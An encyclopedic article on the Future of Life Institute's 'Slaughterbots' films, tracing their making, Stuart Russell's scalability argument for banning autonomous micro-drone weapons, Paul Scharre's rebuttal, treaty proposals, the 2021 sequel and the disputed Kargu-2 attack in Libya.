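# Slaughterbots: The Future of Life Institute's Films Against Autonomous Micro-Drone Weapons

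## The making and release of "Slaughterbots", 2013 to 2017

"Slaughterbots" is a fictional film of just under eight minutes about palm-sized drones that find and kill people with no human choosing the victims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies. They released it in November 2017, as diplomats in Geneva were opening their first formal talks on such weapons. Russell and FLI hoped the film would win support for a treaty against them. A second film, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", followed in 2021.

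### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on AI in war, defines it in nearly those words, and UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". A remotely piloted drone differs because a person watches through its camera and decides when to fire. Russell (2022), looking back on his years in the debate, compared the weapon's autonomy to that of a chess program. The programmers write the code but do not choose the moves, and the program soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. This kind of autonomy requires neither malice nor self-awareness. The weapon acts on information from its camera that the person who launched it did not have at the time.

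States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. The treaty had 125 member states by 2017, according to *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* (McDonald, 2017). The CCW works by consensus, so any state present can block a decision.

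The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations now called Stop Killer Robots, was the first to press for a ban. It launched in early 2013, and late that year the CCW's members agreed to take up the subject (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The Campaign predates FLI, so McDonald was wrong to describe FLI as the body behind it. The Campaign's coordinator in 2017, Mary Wareham, worked for Human Rights Watch.

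Human Rights Watch also got Russell involved by writing to him in February 2013 to ask for his support. He suggested starting with a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. In 2015 he addressed a CCW meeting as an AI expert. He said the talk made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not at all popular with the Americans and the British.

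That July he and other researchers published an open letter through FLI, warning of an arms race in AI weapons and asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell counts 4,667 AI researchers among the signatories, along with nearly 27,000 other people. The *Financial Times* also supported a ban.

The diplomacy moved slowly. In December 2016 the CCW's Review Conference, its main decision-making meeting, set up a Group of Governmental Experts to hold formal talks. The group was due to meet in April 2017, but the CCW's president postponed and then cancelled the session because several states, chiefly Brazil, had not paid their dues. Brazil paid later in the year. The first meeting took place from 13 to 17 November with 86 countries taking part, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign.

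### How the film came about

Crowder (2017) interviewed Russell for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about three weeks after the release, and Russell's answers are the fullest account of the film's origin. He had come to think that he and his colleagues were failing to explain the danger to the public and to officials. He described meeting a very senior US Defense Department official, who told him in all seriousness that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried about what people would do with weapons that worked as intended. He reasoned that if this official had no idea what the researchers were talking about, probably nobody else did either.

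He was also impatient with the debate in Geneva. In a statement he emailed to Gizmodo when the film was released, he complained of ministers and military lawyers "stuck in the 1950s", still arguing over whether a machine can ever be truly autonomous. He thought the philosophical distinctions were irrelevant to the effect of the weapons.

Russell wrote a one-page outline for a film. He happened to meet people from Space Digital, a British film and effects company that could produce it, and they developed a script over several drafts. Little of his outline survived, and the idea of a chief executive giving a sales talk came entirely from the company. According to Russell, FLI agreed to fund the film once the script had roughly taken shape, whereas McDonald says the institute "commissioned" it, which implies an earlier role. Matt Wood wrote the script and Stewart Sugg directed. The crew shot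 some scenes at the University of Hertfordshire and others in Edinburgh, where they could count on empty streets on a Sunday morning for shots of armed police on patrol.

The film-makers kept calling the weapons "drones" for want of a better word. Russell knew that this upset the American government, which did not want its piloted aircraft drawn into talks about a treaty. To find a different name for the title, the film-makers tried to imagine what people would call the weapons once they were in common use. Russell thinks the production team came up with "slaughterbots" as one of ten or fifteen candidates.

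Crowder thought the opening scene used a remote-controlled drone, but Russell told him there was no flying vehicle. Effects artists generated every drone by computer, including the one in the chief executive's hand.

### What the film shows

The film opens with the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms company, presenting a new product on stage in the style of a phone launch. A tiny drone flies around the auditorium, dodges, recognises a mannequin's face and fires an explosive charge into its forehead. The audience claps and laughs. He tells them that the drone's cameras and face recognition are like the ones in their phones. He then says that people are unreliable killers: "They get emotional, disobey orders, aim high" (transcribed by TNW). Next he shows footage of the drone killing several men and says, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys" (quoted by Vice).

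He then moves from one drone to thousands. An aircraft releases them, and they work together to get into buildings. He says a $25 million order buys enough to kill half a city, "the bad half". The customer only has to describe the enemy, whether by age, sex, fitness, uniform or ethnicity: "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy." He tells the room that nuclear weapons are obsolete.

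In the second storyline, other people have the product. Attackers whom the film never identifies use the drones to kill members of the US Congress, and investigators have neither a suspect nor a motive. Further attacks kill politically active students at universities in several countries. The attackers had picked out the students through their social media profiles.

Russell appears at the end for about forty seconds. "This short film is more than just speculation," he says, and he describes what the viewer has seen as the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". Common Dreams, TNW and McDonald all print this wording. Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* has "militarizing" instead, but it also misquotes the first half as "just more than speculation", and the word in the film is "miniaturizing". The difference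 matters a little because "miniaturizing" implies that somebody still had to make the parts smaller. Russell then says that AI could do enormous good, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He says that thousands of his fellow researchers agree, and that "the window to act is closing fast".

This structure leaves viewers unable to tell which parts of the sales pitch Russell would discount. Nearly everything they learn about the drones comes from a fictional chief executive who is selling them, and then Russell, a real professor, vouches for the technology. When Crowder asked whether the weapons were really as unstoppable as the chief executive claims, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" But he added that he knew of no effective countermeasure.

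### The scalability argument

Russell told Crowder that the film was meant to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". This is the scalability argument. When each drone needs a pilot, the number of available pilots limits the size of an attack, and only a large organisation can recruit and train thousands of them. Autonomous drones remove that limit. Russell said "it's the same with death" as with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same loop for each of them, and which buys more hardware when it needs more capacity.

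Russell argued that someone who wants to use a few dozen drones may as well have human pilots, who for now would do the job better, but that anyone who wants to use tens of thousands has to make them autonomous. Autonomy therefore adds little to a small attack, and by that measure the order for enough drones to kill half a city illustrates his argument better than the attack on Congress does. The importance of scale also explains why he thought a treaty would be worth having even if a few criminals ignored it. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, since chemical weapons are not hard to make, yet nobody mass-produces them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise aim to keep large quantities off the market.

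Russell gave the rest of the argument in a 2022 article. Without a crew, a weapon can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter. He imagined one smaller than a tin of shoe polish and estimated that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million of them, though he called this scenario speculative. Because the weapons need no supervision, a few people could launch them all at once. He thought they might be worse for security in some respects than other weapons of mass destruction. They are selective, so an attacker could try to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of a religious group, and leave the buildings standing. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any line comparable to the first use of a nuclear bomb.

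The step from "no pilots" to "no limit on numbers" seems to me hard to dispute as a matter of definition.

Tens of thousands of drones can cause mass destruction only if they stay cheap and most of them get past defences. Both assumptions are open to challenge, and Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), criticised the film on the second point within weeks of its release.

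### What was feasible in 2017

Russell told Crowder that building such a weapon required no research breakthrough and that the AI was "basically available". He said it would in some ways be easier to build than a self-driving car, because 90 per cent reliability would be enough and even 50 per cent would be fine. His claim was still narrower than the film might suggest. He thought a good team could build a single harmless demonstrator within a few months, a quadcopter that would fly into a building, recognise a particular person and hand them a rose.

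The drone in the film did not yet exist. Developers would still have to miniaturise, arm and mass-produce it, and enable it to evade and to attack in groups. Russell guessed that this would take less than two years, given a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project. He omits this large condition from his closing words in the film.

Others, including some of Russell's allies, gave much longer estimates. When he prepared his 2015 talk, Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were saying that such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". At the November 2017 meeting, the Russian ambassador gave a figure close to the campaigners' own. He responded angrily to Russell's presentation, asking why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

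### Release and audience

Accounts of the release date differ. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives 12 November, as does YouTube. The Future of Life Institute's video page, *Slaughterbots* (2017), gives Monday 13 November, and *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) also gives Monday. The film was probably uploaded on the Sunday, and FLI probably counted from the launch in Geneva. Vice gives the Friday before, which matches neither date.

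Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event open to delegates, which the Campaign hosted alongside the official talks. Digital Trends reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the expert group, told people at the conference that "the robots are not taking over the world". He was addressing the fear of a Skynet-style takeover, the misunderstanding that Russell had made the film to correct. The talks ended with an agreement to continue discussions.

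The film drew a large online audience for a piece of arms-control advocacy. *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry*, a fact-checking article, reported more than 2.1 million YouTube views in a little over a month. On 22 December, in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre gave a similar figure of over 2 million and counted dozens of news stories. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later claimed over 70 million views and awards at Cannes for the film in its press release for the sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), but gave no breakdown of the views. Some of the difference must come from copies elsewhere, since the science-fiction channel DUST released the film again on YouTube in October 2019, according to TheTVDB's *Slaughterbots* (2021).

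Some viewers thought the film was real. The fact-checkers wrote their article because readers were asking whether the weapon existed. The film-makers had encouraged the confusion by setting up a website for StratoEnergetics, where they listed the "benefits" of killer robots and admitted only in the questions and answers that the company was invented. Russell recalled that many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. He took this as a sign of how far the technology had come, though the quality of the film's effects may explain their mistake just as well.

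### The first reviews and the charge of sensationalism

Most of the early coverage was admiring and a little shaken. Reporters at Vice, Gizmodo and TNW all compared the film to the television series *Black Mirror*, as did Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*. TNW's writer called it "sheer horror" and thought it closer to *Black Mirror* than to a realistic scenario, but allowed that it seemed plausible. Margaritoff (2017), in *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones*, thought that a film like this might persuade people where a research paper would not. But he took its central point to be that outsiders can hack armed drones, whereas Russell's scalability argument requires only that someone buy them.

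Russell noticed that stills from the film gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in news stories about autonomous weapons, which was much of what he had wanted. Weber later suggested in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary* that the film "might be one of the most influential drone imaginaries to date". An imaginary is a shared picture of what a technology is and will become.

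At CNN, Matt McFarland called "Slaughterbots" perhaps the most nightmarish, dystopian film of the year and said the debate had taken a "sensationalistic" turn. In 2015 the researchers had written in academic language about "armed quadcopters", and now they were warning of "slaughterbots". Critics had made the same complaint about the phrase "killer robots" when the Campaign began. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that complaint soon after the Campaign's launch and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva.

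Carpenter split the 1,000 Americans in a YouGov survey into two halves. One half answered questions about outsourcing targeting decisions to machines, written in dry military language that used the term "autonomous weapons". The other half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". If the label itself frightened people, the second group should have been more hostile, but the difference between the groups' answers fell within the survey's margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and a majority supported a campaign for a ban whichever way she described it. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had. She thought the label had helped with the press, though, and people in the campaign had told her they used it for that reason.

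With 500 people in each half of her survey, a gap of up to about six percentage points could arise by chance, so she might have missed a small effect of wording. She also tested a phrase in a questionnaire, years before anyone had seen the film. Her result is good evidence that a lurid name does little to public opinion by itself, but it doesn't show what eight minutes of realistic footage, including a student's death, might do.

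## The dispute over whether the scenario was realistic

Scharre published his criticism in December 2017 in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers. From 2009 to 2012, he had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy directive on autonomy in weapons. He wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

Scharre accepted that the technology existed but rejected the film's scenario. He said the film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell and three members of FLI, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in the same magazine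 in January 2018, and Scharre answered them in early February.

### Whether governments would build them

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce the drones to kill on a huge scale. Russell and his co-authors wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". That claim about what the weapons could do in large enough numbers doesn't explain why a government would order them for mass killing.

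The two sides also seem to mean different things by "weapon of mass destruction". FLI defined it in 2020 as a weapon with which one person can kill many people with very little supporting organisation. The definition comes from *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most tasks). Scharre was thinking of the size of the attacks that would actually happen. An autonomous drone could meet FLI's definition even if nobody ever bought enough of them for an attack on the scale that concerned Scharre.

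Zachary Kallenborn sided with FLI in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He wanted governments to class armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could exceed any casualty threshold. He also listed Russia, China, South Korea and Britain among the countries developing swarms. But these countries may want swarms for fighting other armies, so his list does not resolve Scharre's doubt about motive.

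### Countermeasures

Scharre was most scornful of the film's claim that people would be helpless. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" small drones. He added that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. The film-makers had anticipated barriers and showed larger drones breaking through walls to let the small ones in. Scharre's answer was several layers of defence.

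Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also runs a small drone company, had come close to the same view a month before Scharre's article appeared, and his reasons show a gap in Scharre's list. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for systems to protect a military convoy from a swarm. Soldiers can shoot at drones and spend heavily on equipment, but city police can't fire bullets or lasers above a crowd or drive around with secret hardware in the boot. Police need something cheap whose stray shots "annoy or injure instead of maim or kill", and Weaver saw no comparable research into that. He proposed that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security fund it through many small grants.

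Some of the countermeasures on Scharre's list may be of little use in the places where the film sets its killings. His argument works best for an army or a parliament, which can afford layers of protection and knows that it is a target, and is much weaker for a lecture hall. Even armies were finding the problem hard some years later. Höpflinger (2022), who heads the Swiss defence ministry's drone and robotics centre, wrote in *Stand und Entwicklung militärischer Roboter* that defence against single small drones was already a new challenge for armed forces internationally.

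Weaver's article is no endorsement of the film's remedy, though. He thought autonomous weapons inevitable and wanted governments to prepare for them.

### Terrorists

Scharre read the film as a story about terrorists, as most viewers probably do, but the film never identifies its attackers. Anyone who reads it that way has to explain how terrorists could get hold of the drones and organise an attack, though neither question matters if a government sent the drones.

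Scharre's article "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'" is gloomier about terrorism than its headline suggests. He thought governments could keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands, but not home-made ones, because the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". He compared these home-made weapons to the cars that attackers drive into crowds.

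A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same objection more bluntly in 2020, calling it unrealistic that an army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. FLI's representative answered that manufacturers would sell such weapons to other states, as Turkey and China already sell drones in regions at war, and that weapons can pass from states to armed groups. The representative cited transfers from Syria to Hezbollah and the close calls during the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure the former Soviet arsenal. The Syrian example is a good one, but Nunn-Lugar is also a case of governments working hard, and with considerable success, to keep the worst weapons out of the wrong hands.

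The size of the attacks is harder to defend. According to Belser and Kipfer's article *Spiel mir den Code vom Tod* (*Schweizer Monat*, 2021), drones in the film kill 8,300 students at twelve universities in one day. Each drone kills one person, so the attackers must have had at least 8,300 of them. In his February answer, Scharre described what armed groups had done in the preceding weeks. One had sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another had used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. The film's university attack needs more than 600 times as many drones as the attack in Syria. Scharre predicted that armed groups would carry out more attacks, with greater scale and autonomy and eventually with true swarms, but he did not think they were likely to reach a scale that deserved to be called mass destruction.

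FLI later conceded most of this argument. In 2020, its representative agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, the far greater risk came from smaller states making or buying the weapons. This makes the film's second half less plausible as a story about terrorists, but it strengthens the case for a treaty, since a treaty can bind states and the companies that supply them.

### What a ban could do

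Scharre also argued that the treaty ban Russell wanted would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons at home, and that it might not even cover the weapons in the film.

Russell answers the objection about home-made weapons by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for a treaty that prevents mass production even if a few criminals ignore it. In January 2018 Russell and his co-authors wrote that Scharre's doubts about a ban were "inconsistent with the historical record". They called the hope that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking".

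This seems a sufficient answer on home-made weapons, since Scharre and Russell were talking about different quantities. It is less certain that the chemical precedent would carry over to drones. Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, objected in *Mind Matters* in 2018 that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, kept killing people with chemical weapons despite the ban, and that treaties help only among the honourable. He wanted to keep developing better military technology. But Russell's claim is about total world production, so a violation by one government doesn't contradict it.

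Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, raises the more serious difficulty that drones have legitimate civilian and military uses and their parts come from ordinary consumer supply chains. Governments therefore have no obvious point at which to step in, and their attempts to restrict drones have largely failed. He still thinks nonproliferation policies can work if governments adopt them before the weapons exist.

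Many industrial chemicals have peaceful uses too, so the chemical weapons treaty bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose and sends inspectors into factories. Inspectors would find drones harder to check, because a piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may look identical from the outside. When the critic on the forum suggested the landmine treaty as a precedent, FLI's representative preferred the Biological Weapons Convention. That is an awkward choice, because the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

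Scharre doubts whether a ban would cover the film's drones because they are precise. The law of war requires fighters to distinguish between combatants and civilians, and a weapon is discriminate if its user can direct it at combatants and spare civilians. Scharre called the film's drones "fairly discriminate", since each kills its target and spares bystanders. A treaty against indiscriminate weapons might therefore not cover them. Russell observed that selectivity makes the weapons more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to kill an ethnic group. That is a good reason to want them banned, but neither it nor the chemical weapons precedent helps show that such a treaty would cover them.

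FLI responded by proposing to define the ban by what the weapons target. In 2020 it suggested starting with weapons that have high potential for abuse and little military value to the major powers, and it put slaughterbots "first in line". Missile defences could stay legal. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell's 2022 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, similarly excluded missile defences from the ban because their targets are not human. A treaty drafted this way would cover the film's drones however precisely they kill, so Scharre's objection depends on the wording that states choose.

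### Agreement about the technology

Scharre answered the four in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He said he wanted to show readers where the two sides disagreed. He thought it important that people could look at the same technology, agree on what was feasible and still expect very different futures. He put this down to sociology, politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as much as to engineering.

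He was largely right about that. What governments will order, how well they will guard it and what terrorists can organise are all questions about how institutions will behave. Even the argument over countermeasures depends partly on whether anyone will pay to protect a university. By February 2018 Russell had a good answer on home-made weapons but not on motive, since no government was known to want a weapon like this for mass killing. Nobody could test defences against such a swarm, because none existed.

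Most outside assessments addressed feasibility, the least disputable part of the scenario. The Economist's *Military robots are getting smaller and more capable* (2017) looked at American research programmes on very small drones. It noted that a palm-sized spy drone was science fiction in 2008 but commonplace by 2017. One of the programmes was due to end in 2022, and the magazine predicted that by then the film's idea might seem "a lot less fictional than it does now". It doubted that arms control would help, because people now knew that "the damn things work". After the First World War, people also knew that poison gas worked, but governments eventually banned the production of chemical weapons.

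In April 2018 the Swiss drone and robotics centre reported that its staff had set off an explosive charge as small as the film's against a model of a human head. They concluded that the victim's chances of survival would be "very small". The test is good evidence that the weapon would kill, but not that a drone could find the right person or get past a defence, or that anyone would build thousands.

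Höpflinger, the centre's head, told Belser and Kipfer in 2021 that the technical know-how for making a slaughterbot was already available. In August 2022, the year *The Economist* had picked, he wrote that most of the individual technologies existed but that putting the film's scenario into practice was still "reine Fiktion" (pure fiction). He also thought nobody had yet coordinated swarms in the necessary way outside the laboratory. This was a strict standard, given that the US Navy had published a video in 2016 of 103 small drones flying in formation after their release from fighter jets.

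### Three years without slaughterbots

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing the weapon in public, even though the film's supporters had kept saying it was cheap and nearly ready. The critic concluded that it was perhaps "really not so easy or useful".

FLI's representative replied that the film was meant to be speculative, and that nobody would fault *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, for depicting a nuclear war that had not happened. The comparison is weak because the superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons by then, and the only open question was whether they would use them. The critic was asking whether anyone would make slaughterbots at all. The representative also pointed to a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, on Turkey's Kargu drones. That was a better answer because it showed a company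 developing an armed drone with autonomous functions, though one such drone is still far from mass production for killing civilians.

The three years are a poor test of Russell's estimate of under two years, because he had assumed a wartime crash programme and nobody is known to have started one. FLI itself estimated in 2020 that a major military could build the weapon in "a handful of years" with a fairly small programme. The absence of any visible programme does support Scharre's suspicion that governments had little use for the weapon, although armies can keep such work secret.

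The two also argued over how much harm a swarm could do. The critic expected the alarm to spread quickly and most people to be safe indoors, and thought that defences would improve along with the drones. FLI's representative called this analysis highly speculative, saying it assumed that attackers would make little progress while defenders were willing and able to protect every soft target. The representative added that the expense of that protection and the fear would themselves be serious harms. The critic answered that many of the limits on a swarm would apply even if nobody had prepared.

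FLI and the critic also disagreed about the film's premise that an attacker could stay anonymous. FLI expected autonomous weapons to be harder to trace. The critic asked whether any drone attacks had gone unclaimed, and how the weapons could both seem risk-free to their users and make escalation more likely. Both could be true if users misjudge the risk, but FLI would need evidence that they do.

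### The argument from indiscriminate attack

Choussat reopened the dispute in July 2026 in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. By then small armed drones, mostly flown by human pilots, were killing soldiers in large numbers in Ukraine. Choussat argues that the pilots are still needed because a battlefield is full of camouflage, decoys and friendly troops, and only people can reliably tell one target from another. Somebody who wants to kill civilians, and doesn't care which ones, doesn't need to tell targets apart in this way. A weapon for mass murder therefore needs less autonomy than one for the battlefield and could arrive sooner. Choussat thinks ethics and the military's other priorities are holding such a weapon back more than engineering is.

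If Choussat is right, Russell's general warning about mass destruction looks stronger, but not the version in the film. The film's fictional chief executive sells drones that choose their victims, killing "the bad half" of a city, whereas Choussat's attacker makes the task easier by not choosing. His argument also doesn't apply to the film's attacks on Congress and the students, in which the drones pick out particular people and spare everyone else.

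He also agrees with much of Scharre's argument about motive. He says most countries have no reason to build indiscriminate drones, because telling targets apart is useful in war, and that the United States and China would gain only a little from them. He expects demand to come from weaker states that want to deter a strong one without nuclear weapons, and perhaps to equip terrorist proxies.

Choussat is much closer to Russell on countermeasures. He reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, and that drones have nevertheless been decisive in Ukraine. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, the version of the article on a discussion forum, applies the figure to drones in general, which is a much broader claim. Either way, a defence can stop most cheap drones and still fail, as Russell implied when he said that 50 per cent reliability would be fine. Ukrainians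 have hung nets over miles of road, which supports Scharre's point about chicken wire but also suggests how much work it takes to rely on it. Choussat accepts that such defences work locally but doubts that anyone could extend them over a whole city. They also have to be in place before an attack.

One reader of the forum version objected that identifying targets would remain the critical limit. The reader argued that attackers willing to kill indiscriminately can already use gas, biological weapons or sieges, and that in nearly every conflict the attacker wants to kill combatants and spare the civilians around them. Choussat agreed about most conventional warfare, but not about terrorism or deterrence. He also worried that some builders would leave out target recognition if it made drones much more expensive.

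Another reader asked what was new in the article, given that conventional weapons can also destroy a country and international law already forbids using them that way. Choussat replied that national security officials are too cautious in forecasting technology, and that drones have advantages over other weapons of mass destruction. Their components are hard to sanction, their owner can claim a peaceful purpose, and they can apply force more precisely than chemical or biological weapons. These advantages explain why a weak state might choose drones as a deterrent. The argument is less convincing for terrorists, who have little need of precision if they only want to kill. The reader is also right about the law, since deliberately massacring civilians is a crime with any weapon. A new treaty would have to add controls on production and sale, which Choussat thinks are the hardest to apply to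 drones.

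## The 2021 sequel and the weapons that followed

FLI released "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()" on 30 November 2021, thirteen days before the CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva. The company behind the first film also made this one. Its managing director, Matthew Nelson, said in Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* that his team took seven weeks to develop the script, film in Hungary, Dubai and Britain, and finish the effects.

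### What the sequel shows

The first film follows a single product from launch to misuse, while the sequel jumps between invented news events and shows a much wider range of machines. A gun in a parked car shoots voters at a polling station. Robot dogs with assault rifles rob a bank, a drone hits aircraft on the ground, and quadcopters loaded with explosives attack a nightclub. TNW's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) also mentions drones that use face recognition to hunt individuals and demographic groups. Fictional developers and military leaders insist throughout that the technology is purely military and won't fall into the wrong hands.

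The journalist David Hambling matched these scenes to real machines in a Forbes article, which American Military University republished as *'If Human, Kill'*. The gun in the car resembles the weapon that assassins reportedly used against an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020. The robot dogs resemble one that the company Ghost Robotics had shown a few weeks earlier with a sniper rifle on its back. Hambling pointed out that the real dog was not autonomous, whereas the film's dogs have no human operator.

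The title imitates a line of code. In a language such as Python, the computer checks the condition before the colon and, if it is true, runs the command after it. The brackets after "kill" are empty, so the command takes no further information about who the person is or what they are doing. The weapons in the film are more selective than this. According to Hambling, they easily tell adults from children and armed people from unarmed ones. The title fits the film's demand better, because FLI wanted a ban that depended on whether the target was human.

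### What FLI asked states to prohibit

FLI took its demand from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the committee's statement to the Geneva talks of August 2021. The committee wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force "against persons directly as opposed to against objects". Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use, with a human supervisor able to step in and switch them off.

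The Future of Life Institute called the ban on weapons that target people a "central tenet" of this position and asked for a new treaty. It has since set out the rest of the position in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which also calls for a ban on unpredictable weapons and those beyond meaningful human control, and for regulation of the others.

A ban on all autonomous weapons would go much further, covering missile defences and Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1980s that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Under the ICRC's scheme, states could keep such weapons, within limits. But the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not always clear. An autonomous drone that attacks a lorry is aimed at an object, even with a driver inside, so much would depend on how strictly states limited the weapons they kept.

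Russell had also discussed a narrower ban. As he recalled in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, brought supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston in late 2019. They considered a minimum weight and explosive payload, to outlaw small anti-personnel weapons while letting the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell saw a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. He thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing at the size limit and a black market to emerge.

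### Reception

The sequel had more than two million views on YouTube by 8 December. Two weeks later, Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, put the total across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at over 10 million, far below the 70 million that FLI claimed for the first film after four years. Elon Musk, who sat on FLI's advisory board, responded to the film with "Yikes." FLI used the sequel to promote an Amnesty International petition.

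Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, welcomed the attention but told Hambling that both films made autonomous weapons look accurate, when real ones were still crude and unreliable. Viewers might even welcome drones that so dependably spared children and unarmed people as an improvement on existing drone strikes. Michel thought real autonomous weapons might be too unreliable to use lawfully, even without a new treaty.

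Jones supplied evidence for this criticism in the same newsletter that promoted the film. He described a US Air Force targeting algorithm that its developers believed was right about 90 per cent of the time, but that was right only about 25 per cent of the time after a subtle change in conditions. FLI reasonably took this as another reason to keep humans in control, but neither film indicates that the weapons might miss.

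Russell thinks both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy, because it distracts from how large numbers of cheap weapons would affect international security. His point is compatible with Michel's, since a weapon can be too unreliable for an army that obeys the law and still good enough for someone who doesn't. The films would be more realistic, and perhaps no less frightening, if their drones sometimes killed the wrong people.

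### The attack in Libya

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote on its page for the sequel, *If Human*, that the 2017 film had "warned the world of what was coming" and that the new one showed that autonomous weapons "have arrived". FLI's main evidence was a 2020 attack in Libya.

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish weapons, began an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a report of 8 March 2021, the UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The experts added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity"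 with an operator.

This is good evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode had reached the war despite an arms embargo. It doesn't show that an operator used that mode against people, or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the retreating troops, and the government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets.

James Vincent made most of these points at the time in an article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints. But he read the experts as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The casualties in the experts' text are among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so the passage contains even less about human deaths than he thought.

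Specialists disagreed about what to infer from the report. Kallenborn told Vincent that it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could be used that way, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. Kallenborn was more cautious in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021). He said the only real question was whether an operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans, and he expected this to be hard to verify because a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode.

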